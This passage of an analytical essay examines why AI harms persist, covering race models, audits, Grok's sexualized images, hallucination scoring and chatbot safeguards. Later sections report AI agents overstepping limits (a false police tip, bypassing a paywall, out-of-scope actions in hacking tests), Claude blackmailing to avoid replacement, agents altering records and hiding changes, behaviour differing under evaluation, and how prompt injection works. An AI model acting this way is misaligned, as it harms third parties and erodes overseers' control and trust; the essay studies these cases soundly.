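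Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. The n teams all choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it makes a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of μ/(en), or at complete safety if that is above 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so adding three teams raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 percent. If e falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety.

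When every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and how safe it can be depends on the size of its lead. To overtake it, the second team would have to undercut its safety level by more than the lead. That is worthwhile for the second team only if the leader's safety level is above the lead divided by e, so the leader goes no higher than that. With e = 1, shrinking the lead from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers the leader's safety level from 0.3 to 0.1.

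Adding rivals can make the race less dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, only the weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from about 2.1 percent with two teams to about 0.5 percent with five.

The teams in this model cut their precautions even though they would lose everything in a disaster. Making developers pay for the harm they cause may therefore not be enough when a cautious developer also loses to a rival, as in the earlier example of a delayed release. However, the model assumes that there is a single prize and that precautions only slow a team down. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong post about the model, objected that developers may need some safety for their product to work at all. Chatbot companies also compete for customers every day and can lose them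 if their product is unreliable.

### OpenAI's "Code Orange"

GPT-5, which OpenAI made ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, was safer than GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. Some users disliked GPT-5, which they found colder, and felt as if they had lost a friend.

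In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four of them, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. That same month, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be more of a friend again. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI had estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people, although the estimate doesn't measure how many of them ChatGPT had made worse.

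As with the GPT-4o update in April, increasing daily use was competing with safety as a priority, this time in a message to the whole company. Turley's words also fit the race model's prediction about close rivals. They are evidence of pressure, but it is less clear that the pressure made ChatGPT more dangerous. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report that OpenAI removed a safeguard to reach its target, and a company can attract users by improving search or coding. In October OpenAI also released an update that it said made the model better at recognizing when users were in distress and calming those conversations. The parents of a California teenager who had killed himself had sued OpenAI over his death in August, so the company was also under pressure to make ChatGPT safer.

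### Naming companies in an audit

An audit of face-analysis software comes closer to an experiment, because it put pressure on some companies and not on others. *Gender Shades*, published by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru in 2018, tested programs that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs came from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, a Chinese company that sells the software as Face++. No program misclassified more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men, 7.1 percent of lighter-skinned women or 12 percent of darker-skinned men, but each misclassified at least a fifth of darker-skinned women.

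Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, adding products from Amazon and Kairos, and published the results the next year in *Actionable Auditing*.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
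| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Amazon and Kairos could also read the published study, but their programs were still about as inaccurate for darker-skinned women as the named companies' had been in that audit.

The first audit did not test Amazon and Kairos, so they may also have improved, from even higher error rates. Five companies is also a very small sample, and Buolamwini and Gebru did not choose the first three at random. The named companies knew which photographs they had failed on, so they may have improved more on this test than in ordinary use. Even so, it is unlikely that Microsoft and Megvii both removed most of their errors in those months for reasons unconnected with the audit.

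It is harder to say what the audit changed, because it both embarrassed the companies and gave them information they may not have had. Microsoft's program was right about 94 percent of the time overall, and a team that looked only at that average would not have seen how badly it did with darker-skinned women. The companies may have resembled the Indian textile firms that neglected profitable methods until somebody explained them. Comparing them with Amazon and Kairos doesn't settle the question, because those two knew from the published study that such programs tended to fail on darker-skinned women but had neither figures for their own products nor bad publicity about them.

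The named companies may not have known they had a problem before the audit, but once they did, they evidently knew how to reduce it. Microsoft attributed its improvement to broader training data and a better classifier, which were standard ways of making such a program more accurate.

### Grok's images of real people

In late December 2025, xAI added a feature to its chatbot Grok that let people on Elon Musk's social network X alter photographs by typing a request. Many asked it to undress women and children, and Grok posted the results publicly. The New York Times (2026) reported that Grok generated more than 4.4 million images from December 31 to January 8, about fourteen times as many as in the nine days before Musk posted about the feature. That total includes harmless pictures. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at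 least 23,000 sexual images of children, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, calculated from a sample.

X at first blamed its users. On January 3 its safety team threatened to suspend people who made illegal images, but announced no change to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). On January 8 X limited image creation to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation on January 12, and Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans. On January 14, two weeks after the flood of images began, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users, according to DW.

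Neither restriction required a new method. The first was a check on whether the user had paid. For the second, xAI could follow its competitors, many of which had blocked nudity for years. Virginia, which sued Musk's companies in November 2026, claims that most major developers had designed their products not to make sexualized images. In its complaint, described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), Virginia also notes that xAI's published instructions told Grok to "assume good intent" and told it that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean a person was underage. xAI could have rewritten those instructions in minutes. No court has ruled on the complaint.

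xAI had reasons to leave things as they were. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, recalls that Musk first laughed at the images and praised X's growth in users while they were spreading. Vergnolle cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. Then the backlash raised the cost of doing nothing, and xAI used safeguards that had been available all along. In the terms of the earlier model, the company's share of the harm rose while the cost of the safeguard stayed the same. Some of the fall in images may have come from fading novelty, but X's first restriction also cut off everyone who didn't pay.

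The second restriction worked less well. TechSpot (2026) mentioned almost immediate reports that users could easily get around it. Reuters later found that Grok still made sexualized images of people even when users said those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit images still on the platform.

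Missing knowledge explains part of why Grok's filters failed. Users traded prompts designed to defeat its limits, and a filter that stops every such prompt is much harder to build than one that stops a plain request. But missing knowledge doesn't explain why a filter would fail when the user openly states that the woman in the picture has refused. Virginia also alleges that people could still make the images through Grok's separate app and website. If so, xAI left a gap that it could have closed with the safeguard it was already using on X.

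The formal investigations have moved far more slowly than xAI did in January. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, so its case concerns only X. Ofcom then tested Grok from its own accounts. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says the regulator narrowed the case in October to X's duties on illegal content and hopes to publish another update by the end of the year. Ofcom can fine X up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. The European Commission's investigation was also unresolved in early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X has filed under existing EU law assessed Grok as a risk.

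Oregon and Virginia sued on the same day. Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each willful violation of its consumer protection law. The developer, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" misused the tool.

X announced its first restriction four days before Ofcom opened its case, and nearly eleven months later neither Ofcom nor the Commission had fined it over the images. Bad publicity and the threat of penalties were apparently enough to produce the quick changes but not to make xAI finish the work, perhaps because most of the attention had moved elsewhere by February.

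### Character.AI stops minors from chatting

Character.AI took longer to respond but made more changes. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had killed himself after months of conversations with one of its characters. The company responded that it had appointed executives to run its safety and content-policy work and hired more safety engineers, according to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), a study of how organizations respond to AI incidents. In December 2024, after two more families sued, it announced a separate, more restricted model for teenagers.

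Further lawsuits followed in 2025, and in September the Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into companion chatbots. On October 29, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25 and limit them to two hours a day until then. California had just passed a law on companion chatbots, and two senators had proposed banning them for minors the day before the announcement, so one can't attribute the company's decision to the lawsuits alone.

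Character.AI needed no scientific advance to stop serving minors, although checking ages online is unreliable. Minors were reportedly less than a tenth of its users, so it could afford to lose them. But withdrawing the chats is weaker evidence for the institutional explanation than fixing them would have been. The company had spent a year trying to make them safer for teenagers before it gave up, and it may not have known how to do so at a price it would accept. The pressure also seems to have changed who could use the product more than how the product behaved, since the Character.AI characters in MIRROR-Eval were still the worst performers in mid-2026.

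Developers can also withdraw a product, fix it and then restore it. In 2023, after a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment details, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data and gave it 20 days to report what it had done. According to Popchanovska and colleagues, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, corrected several of the violations and restored the service that spring. Throughout, it said it believed it was obeying the law. Losing a national market gave OpenAI a reason to make these changes quickly, and it was evidently able to.

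### A hiring law with little effect

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law applies to employers that use software to help choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must have checked the software for bias within the past year, mainly by comparing how often it selects people of each sex and race. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the software, but it doesn't have to stop using software that does badly in the audit.

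For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The law covers only software that largely determines a decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its software does. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer has ignored the law, decided that it doesn't apply or never used such software. The paper's title refers to this ambiguity.

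The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city department responsible for enforcement had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Operators also misdirected most of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line.

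The law put very little pressure on employers, so this doesn't show that they fail to respond to pressure. A first violation costs at most $500, and later ones up to $1,500. Each day counts as a separate violation, so the fines could add up, but only if the employer is caught. Rejected applicants rarely know that software scored them, so most can't complain about it. Missing knowledge wasn't the obstacle, since comparing selection rates takes only simple arithmetic.

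For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru chose which companies to test, paid nothing for their cooperation and published every result under the company's name. Under New York's law, the employer decides whether it needs an audit, hires the auditor and posts the result on its own website. An employer with an embarrassing result therefore has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it.

### How organizations usually respond

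These cases are well known partly because the responses were dramatic. Popchanovska and colleagues looked for more typical cases in 9,705 entries from three collections of AI incidents, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor. They took one news article for each entry and used a language model to extract any responses it described and sort them into 32 types. The model found no response, or no actual incident, for 2,803 entries. This was true of 35 percent of the OECD's entries but only 5 percent of the AI Incident Database's, probably because the two collections choose stories differently.

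Among the remaining entries, 30 to 43 percent involved an investigation of the incident, depending on the collection. Courts, police or regulators took action in 34 to 45 percent. Somebody restricted or withdrew the system in only 20 to 25 percent, and 13 to 16 percent involved compensation or another financial or commercial measure. About 4 percent involved explicit denial or avoidance.

In these figures, a harm leads to an inquiry or a lawsuit more often than to a restriction on the product. This may partly reflect news coverage, since journalists report lawsuits more readily than software updates, and a company that quietly retrains its model may leave no public trace. The low figure for denial has a similar weakness, because a company that says nothing rarely gives a reporter a story.

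The sorting seems reasonably reliable. Two people who labeled 300 of the entries agreed with the language model's labels more closely than with each other's. However, Popchanovska and colleagues recorded what organizations said they would do, and did not check whether the organizations did it or whether it worked. X's January 14 announcement therefore counts as a restriction, regardless of how many users got around it the next day.

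## Which harms persist when developers want to prevent them?

Restricting Grok's images and ending Character.AI's chats with minors required no new science. Other faults have lasted for years even though they embarrass developers or lose them customers. If missing knowledge explains much near-term harm, the evidence should be clearest for faults like these. The best candidates for such faults are false statements, hidden instructions that misdirect AI agents, safeguards that weaken in long conversations, and agents that do more than anyone asked.

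### Why language models still make things up

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. The paper traces such errors partly to the first stage of training, on a huge body of text, and partly to how developers grade models afterwards.

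Suppose every sentence in the training text is true. The trained model assigns a probability to any possible sentence, so one can also use it as a judge, counting a sentence as valid if its probability is above some threshold. A model that imitated the text well and never wrote anything false would be an excellent judge. But the birthdays of obscure people follow no pattern, so no judge can tell a true one from a false one without having seen it. Kalai and colleagues prove that

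error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgment rate − V/E − δ

The misjudgment rate is how often the judge is wrong when half the sentences are true and half are random errors. V is the number of valid answers, and E is the number of plausible wrong ones. V/E is tiny for a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the training text, and ordinary training keeps it small. If the judge can only guess at random, it is wrong half the time, and the model's error rate is close to 100 percent.

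They also show how to estimate how many facts are in this position. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of a sample that appeared exactly once to estimate how much the sample had missed.

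These results are about an idealized model. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the framework defines a fact as a statement that belongs to the source of the training documents. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The 2025 version deals with false statements directly but assumes error-free training text. Real text contains errors, which would probably make models worse.

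The proof still allows for a program that never hallucinates. It could answer some questions from a stored list or with a calculator and reply "I don't know" to everything else, though few people would pay for it. Developers could also teach a model to admit ignorance more often when they refine it after the first stage. Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know."

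If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p. Abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each test and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Abstaining still scores 0, but a guess now has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only if p is greater than t.

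| Chance the guess is right | No penalty | 50% threshold (lose 1 point if wrong) | 90% threshold (lose 9 points if wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −6.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, one responds "I don't know" and the other guesses, getting 6 right. If only correct answers count, the guessing model scores 76 and the other scores 70, even though the guessing model gave 24 false answers and the other gave none. If a point were deducted for each wrong answer, the guessing model would score 52 and the other would still score 70.

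Developers have good reason to want fewer false statements, as Anysphere learned when its support bot invented a policy. The persistence of false statements despite this incentive favors the explanation that technical knowledge is missing. But the second half of Kalai and colleagues' argument largely concerns institutions. Their remedy, changing how benchmarks score answers, requires no new discovery. They call it "socio-technical" because the people who run influential rankings would have to adopt it. Until that happens, a developer whose model abstains when uncertain risks falling behind one whose model guesses.

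Kalai and colleagues did not measure how much changing the tests would reduce confident guessing. A developer can also penalize wrong answers in its own training, whatever the public rankings reward. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. The company said it had used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to block a release, a choice that public rankings cannot explain.

It's also hard to tell how often false statements do damage. The Biggish's *Anthropic finds AI assistants distort reality in 1-in-1,300 conversations, rates climbing* describes an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. "Reality distortion," in which users believe false information from the chatbot, occurred in about one in 1,300 of them. Even that small proportion amounts to a large number of people, but the rate is little evidence of how many of them lost anything as a result.

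### Hidden instructions

An AI agent that reads email or browses the web may follow a stranger's hidden instructions instead of its user's wishes. Security specialists call this prompt injection.

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025) why no complete defense exists. He compares the problem with SQL injection, in which outsiders slipped commands into a website's database. Engineers solved that by keeping commands and data apart, so that the database wouldn't run data as commands. A language model receives its user's request and a stranger's text as a single sequence, with no such boundary between them, and predicts what comes next. Developers can label the stranger's text, train the model to give it less weight, or scan it for suspicious wording. These measures make an attack harder, but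 they don't create the boundary, and an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

He thought there was "a good chance" that nobody would ever fix prompt injection properly. In a July 2026 draft on AI policy, the security specialist ekr (2026) still wrote that nobody knew how to eliminate the risk of a model misbehaving, which is greater when an attacker can feed it text. Test scores are less informative about this problem than about most others, because a defense that stops every attack in a fixed collection may fail when someone rewrites one of them.

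A summary on daily.dev, a site for programmers, lists Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that acknowledge such weaknesses. All four would gain from fixing them, because a cautious business will hesitate to connect an agent to its accounts if a stranger's email can redirect the agent.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, also considers the models unreliable, but he blames companies for relying on them anyway. He argues that companies treat their output as "reliable, predictable, and safe" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and calls this normalization of deviance, after Vaughan's account of NASA. Each month without a serious attack makes it seem safer to give agents more access, and competition discourages any one company from limiting that access.

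The comparison with NASA is imperfect because NASA's engineers believed that the boosters could tolerate the damage, whereas AI companies publish warnings about prompt injection and release the agents anyway. These companies know about the danger and may expect their customers to bear it. Rehberger's diagnosis seems to fit the customers better than the companies, since someone who has approved an agent's last 200 actions without trouble will probably approve the next one without reading it.

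As a safeguard, David C recommends that an agent have no more power than an outsider while it is handling that outsider's text. The agent could then summarize a stranger's email but not pay a bill because of it. He suggests that if the remaining risk is too high, the job may be unsuitable for a language model. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, he admitted that the rule would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents."

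Missing knowledge therefore explains why the weakness remains, but not why a company lets an agent with that weakness move money. The restriction would probably prevent enough harm to justify its drawbacks for an agent with access to a bank account or medical records, but it may well not for an agent that sorts newsletters. So the same technical flaw can cause harm that persists because of weak incentives in one product and because of missing knowledge in another.

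Even a complete fix might take years to reduce the harm. David C recalls that researchers described the database problem in the 1990s, yet attacks peaked around 2010, when few websites had protected themselves. Safer methods became standard only after about a decade of break-ins.

### Safeguards in long conversations

A chatbot's reply depends on the whole conversation, not just the last message, so a safeguard that works at the start may fail hundreds of messages later. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested this with transcripts from 18 people who said they had suffered delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots.

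The researchers selected 589 stretches of conversation, most about 20 messages long, and used them to test newer models. The model being tested replied to each of the user's messages, but the researchers left its reply out of the conversation and continued with the original transcript, so every model faced the same conversation. To score the replies, they had another language model look for 16 behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion or declaring romantic feelings for the user.

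When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0 percent of the time. The rate rose to 41.1 percent when Moore and colleagues included the 350 preceding messages. Conversation length still had an effect after they adjusted for how often each behavior had already appeared, which suggests that models were not just copying bad replies from earlier in the transcript. Each additional 100 messages raised the rate of delusional behavior by about 4 percentage points and made a model about 4 points less likely to discourage harm.

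By 2026, lawsuits over deaths and months of bad publicity had given OpenAI strong reasons to fix delusional behavior in its models. It made progress, but not steadily. The behavior occurred in 32.3 percent of replies from GPT-4 Turbo, about 50 percent from the later GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and 15.6 percent from GPT-5.4.

If missing knowledge had been the only obstacle, the rate should not have risen by half while OpenAI's engineers were learning more. Something else about the newer models made them worse, but the study does not identify the cause. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's training in 2025 to include users' thumbs-up ratings, but that change cannot explain the model's behavior before the update. GPT-4 Turbo was not a safe model that OpenAI could have kept, because it discouraged harm in only 13.2 percent of the relevant replies, compared with 63.2 percent for GPT-5.4. The fall to 15.6 percent came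 after both the pressure and the available methods had changed, so we cannot use it to separate the two explanations either.

Newer or larger models from other developers were not reliably better. Behavior that encouraged a personal relationship with the user rose from 13.6 percent in Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 to 27.0 percent in the much larger Claude Opus 4.7. This suggests that general progress in AI will not solve the problem unless developers work on it specifically.

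An institutional critic could reply that a company can end a long conversation and make the user start again. Based on the self-harm figures, going from the longer transcripts back to the shorter ones would remove about a quarter of the failures. Shorter conversations might do more good than that by preventing some delusions from developing. But they would also interrupt people using a chatbot for long, harmless projects, and would probably reduce the time people spend with it, which some companies use as a measure of success.

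The exact percentages call for some caution. Eighteen people cannot represent everyone chatbots have harmed, and the automated judge agreed with human judgments only 77.9 percent of the time. GPT-4o also behaved much better in the test than chatbots had in the original conversations. That may be partly because the researchers had chosen those conversations for being harmful, but they also suspected that the test left out features of the real product, such as memory of earlier chats. OpenAI and Google helped fund the work.

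### Agents that go further than anyone asked

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes cases in which Claude ran commands on someone else's server, submitted a sensitive form, or bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal.

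In the best-known case, on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing tasks for itself on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out as part of an automated test. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police and asked for information about an unsolved murder. Claude filled in the form, writing that it might have seen someone near the scene who matched "the description," although the website gave no description. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police later found the message in the website's records, marked as spam, and that it had never reached investigators.

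Claude had instructions never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But Anthropic acknowledged, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions." Most people would not need to be told not to invent evidence about a murder, but no designer can list everything an agent should leave alone. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates this problem with a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase.

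Anthropic described most of the behavior in its report as "persistence," meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. Training that rewards finished tasks could easily produce this, much as tests that reward correct answers encourage guessing. Anthropic has a motive to prevent it because it sells agents to businesses. The company also saw it in its internal use of Claude, which is fairly good evidence that it did not know an easy way to train it out.

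Anthropic could have protected the Philadelphia police without solving that problem, though. It could have forbidden all form submissions, run the test on copies of websites, or read its records sooner. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) says Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it. Anthropic told the police nine days later, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable." Anthropic then switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. It could evidently do without that access for a while, though tests without it may predict behavior on the real internet less well.

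More serious incidents had already occurred in tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor the company built in response. If a model tries to break out of a test or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the company blamed the incidents on "a failure of operational security, as well as two alignment issues." Better security could have contained the models, though they would have needed less containment if they had been better trained.

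The institutional failure doesn't seem to require commercial pressure. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also gave Claude Mythos 5 live internet access during a hacking test, as was its standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. The institute has since changed its practice. Its staff had no product to rush to market, so they probably gave the model this access because they underestimated the danger, as Boeing's engineers did with the 737.

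The rate for ordinary customers should be much lower than 21 percent (nine out of 43), because the testers had switched off the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally available models. Anthropic also considered such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

A model that rarely fails one test can fail another much more often. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* by hugobowne, which summarizes an Anthropic safety document, gives failure rates on one test of 25.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.8 percent for the later Mythos Preview. But on another test, which started the models partway through a task, Mythos Preview behaved destructively 18 to 25 percent of the time.

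Tests can exaggerate the danger as well. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar decisions in real use, and all six behaved worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but it behaved much worse when told the wrong purpose for the test and much better when told the right one. Until developers can predict such effects, they can't be sure how much a change in training has improved an agent's behavior outside the test.

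### When somebody finds a method that works

Kalai and colleagues mention a small example of developers adopting a new method without outside pressure. In May 2025, the language model DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK," which contains one. DeepSeek-R1, trained to reason step by step before answering, counted such letters reliably. Other leading developers had also released reasoning models by then. Reasoning improved their products in many ways, so its adoption is weak evidence about what developers would do for safety.

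Anthropic's experiments on blackmail are more informative, because fixing the behavior was unlikely to attract many customers. In 2025, the company placed Claude in invented situations where it could threaten to reveal someone's secret to avoid being replaced. Claude resorted to blackmail in up to 96 percent of test scenarios, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Anthropic later suspected that the model had picked up the behavior from internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in its own survival. In May 2026, the company announced that it had fixed the problem and that newer models no longer behaved this way (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Maybe me too’*).

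The blackmail happened only in experiments, so no victim could sue and Anthropic had no lost sales to recover. The experiments did bring bad publicity, but Anthropic had published them itself. Outside pressure therefore probably changed little between the discovery and the fix. Anthropic used the fix in its models once it had one, as the technical explanation predicts.

However, Anthropic gave up nothing that users valued when it adopted the fix, because no customer wants an assistant that blackmails people. Many users do like flattery and confident guessing. A method that removed those traits without making a chatbot less popular would probably spread just as quickly, but the blackmail case gives little reason to expect the same of a method that drove users away.

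The fix also seems to have been narrow. Anthropic credited it with substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but later published case studies in which agents altered records, hid a change to a program, mislabeled a transcript and coached a person who was acting on their behalf.

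## Do institutions decide what becomes known?

Hidden instructions and invented facts remain problems even though developers would gain from solving them. That favors the technical-knowledge explanation, but only if incentives did not cause the gap in knowledge. Researchers mostly study what somebody will fund or publish, and companies choose which effects of their products to measure. Schneier made a similar point when he blamed sycophancy partly on developers' priorities. If weak incentives cause most gaps in knowledge, then missing knowledge is part of the incentives explanation rather than an alternative to it.

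### How much research goes into safety

Safety papers rose from 0.5 percent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025 at ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) calculated these shares by using language models to classify 69,290 papers by title and abstract. It defined safety research as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. It counted research on discrimination or privacy as ethics, which made up another 6.0 percent in 2025, and work on the reliability of narrower systems as neither.

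*Still a drop in the bucket*, from ETO, a research-data project at Georgetown University, found that safety made up only about 2 percent of all AI research in data through 2023, despite using a much broader definition of safety. This conflicts with Silva's estimate less than it seems to, because safety papers were only 1.5 percent of Silva's total in 2023 and most of the growth came afterwards.

Neither figure shows that safety gets too little attention. Paper counts are a poor measure of spending, companies don't publish all their safety work, and nobody knows what the right share would be. The kind of evidence researchers used is more informative. Near-term harm comes from deployed systems by definition, yet only 0.8 percent of the safety papers and 4.8 percent of the ethics papers (about 220 papers in six years) drew on such systems. The true number must be somewhat higher, since abstracts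 leave things out. But almost 94 percent of safety papers relied on automated metrics, such as benchmark scores. One likely reason is that anyone can download a benchmark, while studying a chatbot's real users usually requires the company's permission.

Silva mainly argues that the field's definition of safety leaves out harm to Black people. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in its abstract. Silva acknowledges that counting bias as ethics makes this result partly true by definition, but the papers' own wording also supports it. Only three of 254 papers about race described the harm in safety terms. Several of the others found that filters for toxic language, a typical safety measure, worked badly for speakers of African American English. A field's definitions can therefore influence which harms its members look for. But ethics researchers did study this harm, so the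 knowledge was available to any developer.

### Why practitioners neglected their data

In 2020, researchers at Google interviewed 53 practitioners in India, the United States and four African countries who were building AI systems for purposes such as detecting cancer, approving loans and catching poachers. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, reported that 92 percent had experienced at least one "data cascade," in which an early problem with data leads to worse problems later. For example, models trained on clean images of eyes failed to detect disease when there were specks of dust on the images. One team predicted where poachers would strike, then learned from the patrollers that its data lacked most past attacks. Some of these problems took two or three years to appear.

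The practitioners knew that data mattered, but they neglected it because improvements to data were hard to track and brought little recognition, whereas a new model could lead to publications and a better job. Clients expected "magic" and were reluctant to pay for careful data collection, and deadlines left little time for it. The practitioners' university courses had also used small, clean datasets, so many didn't know how to collect data or deal with messy records.

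Sambasivan and colleagues judged the cascades largely avoidable. A few practitioners had found a remedy for the dust problem, which was to deliberately add some poor images to the training data. The soccer-ball cutters in Sialkot ignored a better die for a similar reason, because they had to do the extra work and gained nothing from it. But Sambasivan's team recruited participants partly through professional networks and relied on their memories, and the interviews took place before ChatGPT existed. The 92 percent figure also includes people who had met only a small problem, and many cascades wasted time without injuring anyone.

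### What OpenAI measured first

In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. OpenAI did not study how ChatGPT affected users' emotional well-being until the fall of 2024, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A new voice mode prompted the study. It seemed so human that outside testers told it "I'll miss you" when their work ended.

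OpenAI's safety researchers worked with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to analyze survey answers from more than 4,000 users and run a month-long trial with 981 people recruited to use ChatGPT every day. To their surprise, the chatbot's voice made no difference. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy users' conversations also had more emotional content, and some of them gave the chatbot pet names.

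This doesn't show that heavy use harmed anyone, because people who were already lonely or unwell may have turned to ChatGPT more often. The result was still awkward for a company that judged its product partly by how often people came back.

The study came about four years after OpenAI's staff first worried about vulnerable people who depended on Replika. Four years somewhat overstates the delay, since Replika was another company's app and ChatGPT had been public for less than two years. But surveys and month-long trials are ordinary methods, and OpenAI could have used them as soon as it began counting daily users. The following April, it still had no sycophancy test in place.

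The researchers had suspected the voice, and their surprise is evidence on the other side, because acting on that suspicion without a study would probably have done little good. And no law required OpenAI to investigate.

### Reasons not to look

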